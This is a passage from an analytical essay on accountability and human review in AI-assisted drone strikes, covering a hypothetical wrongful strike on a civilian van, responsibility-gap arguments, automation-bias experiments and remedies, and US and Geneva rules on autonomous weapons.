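Moral responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among people, so Halyna's failure to ask about the road does not make the ministry's silence any less wrong.

Petro probably committed no war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them, and Petro lacked that intent because he mistook his target for an army truck. The answer would be less clear if he had noticed the ladder and approved the strike without caring what it meant. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough, but lawyers commonly read the International Criminal Court's statute more strictly. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability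 Gaps*, expects the law to focus more on which risks a person could foresee, and expects more cases about failing to supervise or stop an attack. When she wrote, nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

Command responsibility has a lower standard, because "should have known" covers a commander who was negligent. But it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If Petro committed none, Halyna would probably not be liable under this doctrine, even if she was careless.

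In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test and update the software, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring it. Commanders would also have to seek out reasonably available information, so Halyna could not rely on a general assurance that the model worked. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders.

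The proposal tries to fix a real weakness in the law, which lets Halyna benefit from not having asked. But Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent, and a subordinate without intent cannot commit a crime that requires it. Judges would have to convict the commander for a bad result, which comes close to the strict liability that Scharf and Bazzy reject. Developers also cannot halt a strike, so they lack the effective control that the doctrine requires. Legislators could instead make it an offence to use a weapon recklessly, which would not require the law to treat a detector as if it were a soldier.

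The second proposal is more convincing. It would make people liable as accessories if they *knowingly* rely on AI in ways that make unlawful attacks more likely. That could cover an official who read the annex, understood it and sent the model to the front anyway.

Some AI-assisted strikes raise legal questions about the harm commanders accepted, rather than about an honest mistake over the target. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, whose location an AI tool had estimated from intercepted calls. Citing press reports, they write that the military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool seems to have been right about where he was, so the legal question is what harm the commanders expected and why they accepted it.

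A state can be responsible for a wrong strike even if no individual is found guilty. SIPRI (2022) explains that a state is responsible for any breach of IHL attributable to it, while only serious violations are war crimes. State responsibility is collective because armies carry out their legal duties through many people at different stages.

In the van case, the relevant duty is to do everything feasible to verify the target. The ministry knew about the vans, and Halyna had time to send a second drone. Neither she nor Petro knew enough to be guilty of a crime, but the state as a whole had the knowledge and means to avoid the mistake, so it probably broke the law. The state is not automatically responsible for a private developer's carelessness, but it is responsible for its decision to approve and field the model.

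The state would have a good defence if it had tested the model properly and warned its crews, and the van had looked exactly like an army truck. Unintended harm to civilians is not always unlawful. If the strike was unlawful, the state may owe compensation under the First Additional Protocol, but nobody goes to prison. The families may also struggle to claim compensation. If the repairmen were citizens of the state that killed them, living under enemy occupation, no foreign government would press the families' case.

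### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a deeper problem than gaps in criminal law. The best-known argument comes from Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a philosophy article that has the same title as Article 36's later policy paper. He imagines an aircraft that knows a column of soldiers has surrendered and bombs them anyway, for reasons of its own. His argument has five steps:

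1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in a war. We owe our enemies that much respect, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what the machine did if they disclosed its limits. A truly autonomous machine also makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because orders influence a machine that chooses its own targets but do not determine what it does.
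4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons for which this is the normal result. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to deserve punishment.

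Michael Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) that this picture is incoherent because the machine makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow can answer that children also make decisions they are not responsible for. His comparison may work for a future machine with aims of its own, but Petro's drone has no aims. Its detector turns an image into scores, and people chose the training data, the threshold and the road. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that it lands in the wrong place. His original argument therefore does not cover the van.

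Others accept that there may be a responsibility gap but think people can fill it. The philosopher John Danaher's essay for IEET, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, points out that the law has long had doctrines for dealing with people who direct others to do harm. These would help against a commander who uses a machine to avoid blame, but less when everyone meant well. A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does. This would be fairer to the officer than unexpected blame, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone the cause of a mistake. An army might also choose an officer it didn't intend to punish.

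Bo's article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that the gap is not new. A soldier who attacks a car, honestly believing it is a tank, commits no crime, and neither does a crew whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they widen the gap, and they may narrow it by making fewer mistakes.

Heller is right that Petro would also go free if he had misidentified the van through binoculars. Bo objects that nobody can cleanly compare human and machine errors when each leads to the other, and that armies too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. Her second objection is especially strong here because the engineers had measured how often the model confused vans with trucks before anyone used it. The first such strike may be an honest mistake by everyone at the front, but the ministry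 could hardly call the tenth an honest mistake on its own part.

### Blame for the nearest human

Sparrow fears that nobody will be responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person. She studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility may fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the comparison quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Bo cites Elish's finding that pilots remained the focus of responsibility even as automated systems took over control of the flight.

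Petro is in that position. He was the last person to act, and anyone can understand what he did. The ministry can say that its software only gave advice and a human made the decision. Sparrow saw part of this problem. He thought human approval would avoid his dilemma for a while, but asked whether a fighter pilot would still be responsible for destroying a target that an AI had wrongly displayed as hostile.

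Bo mentions the "forced error", a human mistake that earlier features of the system made inevitable. One could test for this by showing the same six seconds of video to other trained operators. If nine out of ten approved the strike, a different operator would probably not have saved the repairmen, and punishing Petro would not prevent a similar strike. If nine out of ten noticed the ladder, Petro looks careless. The argument about crumple zones is a reason not to blame operators by default, but it doesn't excuse one who has stopped looking at the pictures.

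The problem changes for a person who only launches the device, which illustrates Wood and colleagues' warning that objections to one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Suppose Petro releases a drone with orders that Halyna wrote, and it finds the van after losing its link. He never saw the van, so even a hasty investigator would find it hard to blame him for misidentifying it. Sparrow's argument comes closer to fitting this case, because no human picked the van. But Halyna picked a class of vehicle and a road that civilians used, and she is responsible for that risk much as an artillery officer would be.

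This holds only if Halyna knew the risk. Bo notes that many people see the commander's responsibility as a way to close the accountability gap. But if the ministry had given Halyna a false error rate, she would be the one in the crumple zone. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone who both understands the model and accepts responsibility for using it. The engineers understood the model and Halyna accepted responsibility for using it, but nobody did both.

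### What an investigator would need

The drone destroys itself and any data stored on it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave few traces such as operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The reported test near Chasiv Yar became public only about two years after it allegedly took place, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

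The wreck of the van would fit two accounts. In one, the model mislabelled the van and Petro approved the strike. In the other, Petro correctly approved an attack on an army truck, and the tracker switched to the van after the link dropped. An investigator would question the model's error rate and Petro's check in the first case, and the developer's design of the target lock in the second. Without the image that Petro approved, the investigator might never find out which account is true.

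The operator's side can keep much of the evidence:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Video as the screen showed it, with boxes, labels and scores | What Petro saw, and whether the ladder was visible |
| Times of the alert, the approval and the loss of the link | How long he had |
| A copy of the model and its settings | Whether it makes the same mistake again |
| The order and the limits loaded into the drone | What Halyna allowed |
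| Test results, and who received them | Who could have known about the vans |
| Earlier false alerts and refusals | Whether operators were really checking |

All of these records can be kept away from the drone, where the explosion won't destroy them. Investigators with a copy of the model could run it on the saved video and on pictures of other vans. The results might differ slightly from the model's output in flight, because radio links often compress or degrade the picture. Once the link fails, nobody on the ground can record what the drone's camera sees, though a reconnaissance drone at a distance could film the strike. If the drone never had a link, the model, the order and the test results may be the only records left.

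Records are more useful when someone compares them across units. Suppose 50 crews each carry out 20 strikes a month, and one strike in 200 hits a civilian van. A single crew would make this mistake about once in ten months and might put it down to bad luck. A headquarters that collected all the reports would see about five cases a month, and its commanders could not claim for long that they had no reason to know. That gives an army a reason to avoid collecting the reports, so the duty to keep them should not depend on the commanders they might incriminate.

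A log that shows only who pressed "approve", and when, could do harm, because an investigator would learn Petro's name but nothing about the one van in twelve. An army could keep the full records from the enemy by storing them under seal and giving access only to investigators outside Halyna's chain of command.

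## Whether human review improves the decision, and what makes it better

An army could use the records that help investigators after a wrong strike to check, before another one happens, whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

### When a reviewer helps

In the hypothetical flight over 1,000 objects, the detector raised 18 correct alerts and 20 false ones. The table shows the strikes that would follow with no reviewer and with each of three reviewers.

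| Reviewer | Right strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Careful: stops 75% of wrong alerts and 10% of right ones | 16.2 | 5 | 24% |
| Hurried: stops 10% of wrong alerts and 2% of right ones | 17.6 | 18 | 51% |
| Coin toss: stops half of each | 9 | 10 | 53% |

The coin toss halves both the wrong strikes and the right ones, so the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same. A headquarters that counted only wrong strikes would mistake this for good review. If a reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong alerts and a share *l* of the right ones, the ratio of wrong to right strikes is multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *l*). That factor is 0.28 for the careful reviewer, 0.92 for the hurried one and 1 for the coin toss. A crew that distrusts its detector could push the factor above 1 by refusing a larger share of right alerts than of wrong ones.

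Even with good review, most strikes can also be wrong if the detector is searching an area with few real targets. On the second invented flight, where only 2 of the 1,000 objects were military vehicles, the careful reviewer would leave about 1.6 right strikes and 5 wrong ones, so about three in four would still be wrong.

An army therefore has to measure both *d* and *l* with the picture quality, delay, alert rate and seconds per alert that crews will have at the front, since a reviewer who is careful at a desk may be hurried there. It cannot learn either number from a rule that a human must approve every strike, because careful and hurried reviewers both comply with that rule.

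An army could test whether a crew relies less on a bad detector by having the same crew use both a good one and a bad one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, a 2019 paper on how much people contribute when a machine advises them, used a similar design with 60 participants, who sorted items with both an accurate aid and a less accurate one.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

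Outside the military, people working with a machine have often done worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks that average down: the combination gained 0.46 where the human was better and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

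The same researchers found a similar pattern in newer studies of generative AI, which they report in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with small human audits, and the results varied widely between experiments. Neither average predicts what happens in a strike, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a human check improves the decision. They are also a reason to ask whether the person or the AI is better at each part of the job. For example, a crew with clear video will probably beat a detector at noticing raised hands, while the detector may be better at telling two armoured vehicles apart.

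*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to targeting. Members of the public used a simulated radar screen to classify objects as hostile or not, checking speed, altitude, origin and other data against a decision tree. Following the tree correctly would catch 87 per cent of the hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6 per cent of the others. The software used a cruder tree, which caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 18 per cent.

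Each object took a person 9 to 15 seconds, so they could handle about ten in a two-minute round. The computer then labelled any leftover objects at random. A simple model, in which people handle ten objects properly and the computer labels the rest at random with equal odds, matched the measured rates to within ten percentage points. With 15 objects in a round, the model predicts that the overloaded person would catch about 75 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others, slightly worse than the software on both measures.

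The rise in wrongly flagged objects comes entirely from labelling the leftover objects by coin toss. If the computer had labelled them all "not hostile", the model's rate of wrongly flagged objects would be only 3 per cent, but the share of hostile objects caught would fall further, to 58 per cent. Real operators may do worse, because the researchers discarded ten of the first 28 participants for finishing too few tasks.

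Calculations like these usually assume that the person and the machine have independent information. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which estimates how much a human contributes to a joint decision, makes this assumption explicitly. But a drone reviewer often looks at the same video as the detector, so a shadow that resembles a gun barrel can lead both to the same mistake. The reviewer adds more when they know something the camera can't show, for example because the reconnaissance crew called to say that the howitzer left an hour ago.

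### The case for removing a hurried review

If a hurried reviewer lets 18 of 20 wrong strikes through, an army might reasonably ask why it should keep the review. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He accepts that armed robots will never behave perfectly but is convinced they can obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

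He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent reported hitting or kicking non-combatants or damaging property without need, and 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating people. But these were troops on the ground, and cruelty is a different failing from mistaking a van for a truck in a blurred picture. Removing the reviewer also leaves the commander in place, and the software will carry out an attack ordered out of revenge that a crew member might have refused.

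Arkin gives several reasons why machines could do better. They apply unevenly to drones.

A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, but a drone pilot several kilometres from the target already has most of the same advantage.

Software doesn't get tired, and stress doesn't make it distort data to fit expectations. Arkin cites the Vincennes, where the ship's system was right and the crew was wrong. In the Patriot shootings, however, the system was wrong, so the two cases together support only the weaker claim that whether software or people make better judgments depends on the system and the situation.

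In a well-connected network, machines can also plausibly combine information from many sensors faster than people can. But a drone that has lost its link has only its own camera and a cheap chip, so this advantage is weakest in the same conditions that make human review difficult.

Speed alone is a good reason to skip human review in some cases. An interceptor chasing an attack drone through empty sky may miss it if someone has to approve the last turn, and there are few bystanders to mistake for the target. But a 14-second review rarely affects whether an attack on a truck succeeds, because the drone keeps flying during the review.

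Arkin himself lists "superior target discrimination", above all telling combatants from non-combatants, among the problems still to be solved. His thesis is therefore about what future machines might do, and the detector tests described earlier provide no evidence that cheap onboard models can do it yet. In a later newspaper article, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) stresses mixed teams in which soldiers and machines can monitor everyone's conduct. That fits a more modest design in which a pilot must approve every strike and software can only veto it. The software could then block a strike by an angry or exhausted pilot.

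### The case for keeping a person

Current detectors lack the context to judge an attack, as critics say, but a person with 14 seconds and a poor picture has little context either. The need for context is a strong argument for unhurried human judgement before launch, and for a final check when the reviewer could recognise a bus or a surrender. It gives little reason for a final check when the reviewer has only eight pixels to look at.

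Another worry is that every drone with the same model makes the same mistake. Suppose an army carries out 200 strikes a day, each by a different crew. If each crew independently misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time, the army can expect about ten wrong strikes a day and will rarely see more than 20. If the drones instead share a model that works well on most days but fails everywhere on one day in twenty, perhaps after the first snow, the average is still ten a day. But all 200 wrong strikes happen on the same day, before anyone has time to react.

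A shared model can repeat a mistake on every system that uses it, but developers can correct them all with one update, whereas retraining 200 crews takes months. Human reviewers protect against a shared mistake only if they can recognise it and don't all defer to the same wrong label.

The objection from dignity doesn't depend on error rates. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow, the philosopher behind the responsibility-gap argument, replies to Arkin that "better than humans" is enough only on a controversial moral view that judges actions by their results. Sparrow accepts that discrimination would be much easier for machines in narrowly restricted settings. He also concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Anyone persuaded by this should also be uneasy about hurried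 review, because if Lesia confirms a strike on a man by reflex, she has hardly thought about him.

Escalation is the least tested of the worries. Drones that attack without review could respond to one another faster than commanders can step in, and a drone that has lost its link can't be called off if a ceasefire begins. Kahn and colleagues present their cadet study in the context of such fears of miscalculation, but the cadets identified aircraft on a screen, which can't show how a crisis would unfold. A mistaken strike on a truck might start the fighting along a tense border, while in the middle of a full-scale war it would probably change little between the two governments.

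### Not striking

Much of this argument assumes that somebody or something has to attack. An army can also let the target go.

Suppose a headquarters considers one wrong strike as bad as losing two right ones. With no review, the first flight scores 18 − 2 × 20, or −22. The hurried reviewer raises the score to about −18, and the careful reviewer raises it to about +6. Not attacking scores zero, which is better than every option except careful review. Even if the headquarters considered killing a farmer no worse than missing a howitzer, attacking with the hurried reviewer would be slightly worse than not attacking.

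Such a score can help with planning, but it isn't a legal test. A crew may not attack something it knows to be a tractor, however many howitzers other strikes destroy. Holding fire also risks lives, because a howitzer that survives may kill people that evening. The headquarters has to include those deaths in the value it puts on a correct strike, and if that value is high enough, the score favors attacking. The headquarters can also decide case by case, attacking a howitzer that a reviewer can see clearly and holding fire on a blurred object beside it.

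### Remedies and how well they work

An army that wants to keep the review can try to get hurried reviewers to take more care. The table's glancing and reading times are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Evidence from | Time it costs during a review |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed uncertainty | Civilian tasks only | A glance |
| Explanations | Civilian tasks only | About 1 second for a visual detail, 4 for a sentence |
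| Judging before seeing the answer | Civilian tasks and one small simulated drone task | None measured for X-rays; 30 seconds in one online design |
| Planted false alerts | Airport security and simulated surveillance | One extra review per planted alert |
| Workload limits | Civilians at a simulated military radar | None, but fewer alerts get a review |
| Training | US cadets, not assigned at random | None |
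| No attack if the link fails | Arithmetic only | None |

**Displayed uncertainty** helps if the confidence score is lower when the software is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66 per cent of the time but whose confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation as the chance that a random right answer had a higher score than a random wrong one. When that chance rose by ten percentage points, the joint accuracy of person and AI gained about two points over the better of the two alone. A detector would not bring this benefit if its scores stayed high when it made mistakes in unfamiliar snow.

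**Explanations** have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. For a drone crew, this favours enlarging the part of the image that shows the supposed gun barrel, which a reviewer can check at once. A one-sentence written explanation would take more than a quarter of a 14-second review to read, and it might make a wrong label more persuasive.

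**Judging first** makes people less likely to copy the machine's mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, these obstacles cut the share who followed it from 64 to 48 per cent and raised correct answers from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the obstacles prevented only some of the errors the AI caused. Across all the questions, the obstacles made no significant difference to accuracy.

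Experts show a smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists reviewed X-rays with AI flags. Those who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71 per cent of them, and those who first made their own diagnosis agreed with 65 per cent. On findings where experts seldom disagree, diagnosing first raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96 to 94 per cent when the AI was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, so they rejected much of its correct advice.

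Both groups spent about three minutes on an image, far longer than a strike crew usually has. Such designs can also have no effect. *AI Watchdog* mentions three that did not reduce bias among 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. A drone's display could show the frame for two seconds before adding the label, much like the delayed cue that helped Baker's volunteers. An army would need to test whether two seconds is enough for the crew to form an opinion and whether they can spare that time.

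**Planted false alerts** remind reviewers that the software can be wrong. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into luggage X-rays and tell screeners afterwards how they did. Maguire and Dunn evaluated this method for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner that flags suspicious bags automatically. Screeners had to distinguish false alarms from real threats, much as a drone crew has to distinguish tractors from howitzers.

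The method addresses people's tendency to miss rare events. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports an experiment in which people watching simulated security cameras missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. Wrong alerts from a good detector are also rare, so reviewers may miss them too.

Planted alerts also measure *d*, though slowly. If a crew stops 15 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent. For airport screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data to get a big enough sample and using a large, representative library of images. The set should also include real targets, or a crew that refuses everything will get a perfect score. The army must keep planted alerts away from any drone that could act on them, so recorded or reconnaissance video is safer. Planting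 one alert for every twenty real ones would add only 5 per cent to the workload.

**Workload limits** are needed because people in the radar experiment could handle about ten objects in two minutes. An army can add reviewers, let some alerts go unanswered, or choose more carefully which alerts people see. Kaza and colleagues tested the last option, weighting a missed hostile object more heavily than a false alarm. Their software sent people the objects for which it predicted human review would most reduce the weighted errors, and decided the rest by itself. With 14 participants, this produced significantly lower weighted errors than sending objects at random. A version for strikes could let software dismiss doubtful alerts but never approve an attack, and would probably need to weight false alarms more heavily than missed hostile objects.

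**Training** takes up no time during a flight, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But it is unclear which part of their training to copy. In Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted how often people followed wrong advice once the model controlled for whether they were cadets. Practice on the job may matter more than lectures about AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work.

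**A default of no attack** protects people when a review is cut off before it finishes. Suppose jamming interrupts three in ten reviews on the first flight, and the careful reviewer handles the rest. If the drones attack whenever the link fails, they make about 17 right strikes and 9.5 wrong ones, so 36 per cent of strikes are wrong. If they break off instead, they make about 11 right strikes and 3.5 wrong ones, and the wrong share falls back to 24 per cent. The default therefore prevents 6 wrong strikes but also 5.4 right ones.

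The enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the drone. This is the main military objection, and the reason armies wanted onboard guidance. A narrower default would let the drone finish attacking a vehicle that a person has already approved as a target, but forbid it to attack anything still under review. Under either default, pilots might respond by approving earlier, before the jamming starts and while the target is still too small in the picture to judge. A trial would therefore have to record when crews approve targets as well as which targets they approve.

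## The rules that states and companies have set

An army could run such a trial by choice, but American forces have to test armed drones with autonomous functions. The strictest rules, both in force and under negotiation, concern weapons that attack without a human decision. Many of them don't apply to a drone that attacks only what its operator approves, even if the operator gives the approvals little thought.

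### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds only the US armed forces. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so an armed American drone that draws boxes around trucks for its pilot to approve as targets must meet the requirement.

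The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement in this sense means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The primer also cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement hours before a strike.

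The Directive's requirements for testing and design are more concrete. The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get input, so it would have to break off once it passed those limits. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and operators must be trained in what the system can't do. But the Directive sets no minimum time for a review, and it doesn't require the armed forces to measure how many wrong alerts their operators stop.

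Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that someone will watch for changes in the environment or the data that could make the weapon fail, such as the first snowfall in which a detector operates.

The table applies the Directive to five hypothetical American systems.

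| System | Judgement and testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that attacks only what its operator approves | Yes | No |
| The same drone with a mode for finding its own targets when the link fails | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone that flags possible targets | No | No |
| Fibre-optic attack drone that a pilot steers by hand | Probably not | No |

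A drone with a search mode needs the senior review even if its pilots rarely use that mode. An army could skip the review by declaring that it does not intend to use the mode, but its commanders would then need approval before using it.

The exemption for supervised defences covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous, and only if the weapon fires at equipment, not people. A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, despite the 2003 shootdowns.

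The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire. Suppose software on an unarmed American drone flags a truck, and a pilot in another unit flies a fibre-optic drone into it. The Directive may cover neither aircraft, even though the software prompted the strike. The laws of war still apply to the attack.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A recent law requires the department to notify Congress of such waivers. Another requires a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit these weapons.

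### How firmly the American rules hold

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the Directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The department could revise the text without publishing it immediately, but it has to inform the defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain the reasons.

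The phrase "specific target group" is one candidate for revision, since a weapon that attacks only a group chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the article finds it unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one. Under the Directive, a general class or a particular model of tank is not a specific group, so a swarm that could attack any tank in the area would not be semi-autonomous. The Directive doesn't settle whether the scattered tanks are still the formation that the commander chose, or how the software would distinguish them from other tanks.

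Other American documents point towards less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The doctrine describes current practice as humans initiating actions, but it now envisages systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the doctrine calls reliance on AI a source of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But if commanders adopted the arrangement it describes, an attack would go ahead unless the person monitoring it objected.

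Rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

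The department has more than 300 AI projects, so ten officials are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance, while the Directive is binding. Still, monitoring after deployment is how an army would discover that a model has begun to mistake vans for trucks.

Ukraine's public position is much shorter. Its Ministry of Defence insists that a person makes the final choice, which, taken literally, rules out a drone that picks its own truck after losing contact. The position also covers systems in which a human approves recommendations, but it requires only that approval, so Lesia's reflexive confirmations would satisfy it. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, favours a move to fully autonomous systems.

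### When a software update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to review any new weapon they develop or acquire to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Directive also requires legal reviews, including when a weapon is modified.

A drone that waits for human approval is still a weapon, so the duty covers it. It is less clear whether the duty covers a program like Avengers, which finds targets for many weapons but fires none of them. An army could call such a program an information system and exempt it from the duty.

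Reviewers of a new gun can examine a design that will stay much the same for years, but a drone's detector may change every few weeks without any visible change to the aircraft. In the invented van case, the model labelled one high-roofed van in twelve as an army truck. Suppose the developer retrains it for winter, which improves its recognition of snow-covered tanks but doubles the error on vans to one in six. The list of target classes stays the same, and the developer's headline accuracy figure rises.

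A small test could easily miss the change. If the developer tries the new model on 12 vans, there is a 38 per cent chance that it mislabels no more than one, the old model's average. With 60 vans, the chance that it does no worse than the old average falls to about 5 per cent. So a reviewer needs to know how many vans the test included as well as the result.

The existing rules use qualitative terms to define which updates need another review. The Directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A draft of the Geneva text calls for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its expected effects. A developer could in good faith regard the winter model as routine maintenance under either test, because nobody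 set out to change what the drone attacks.

Pressure to move quickly is growing. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo on weapons for use against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth also tells commanders in the memo to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

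A quick review is easier to defend for interceptors, which mostly attack other drones, than for drones that attack trucks. Ten days can also be plenty of time for a lawyer who has good test results. But if a developer released a new model every week, each would come out before the review of the previous one had ended.

Armies need fast updates for safety as well as for combat. The Directive requires the makers of autonomous weapons to show, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. It also requires testing after changes, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Lawyers could combine speed with testing by approving a weapon together with a fixed set of tests, including many vans, ambulances and tractors, and an error limit for each. An update that stayed within the limits could go to the front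 the same day, and any other would go back to the lawyers. The tests would need regular additions, or developers would train models to pass them.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 states were part of the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements are not binding. Governments had told the group to draft them without prejudging what kind of instrument they might become.

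At a preparatory meeting soon afterwards, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised what the group had agreed. According to the United Nations transcript, the agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. They also include measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. The remaining measures cover responsibility and accountability.

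The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, spelled out what such control might involve:

- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
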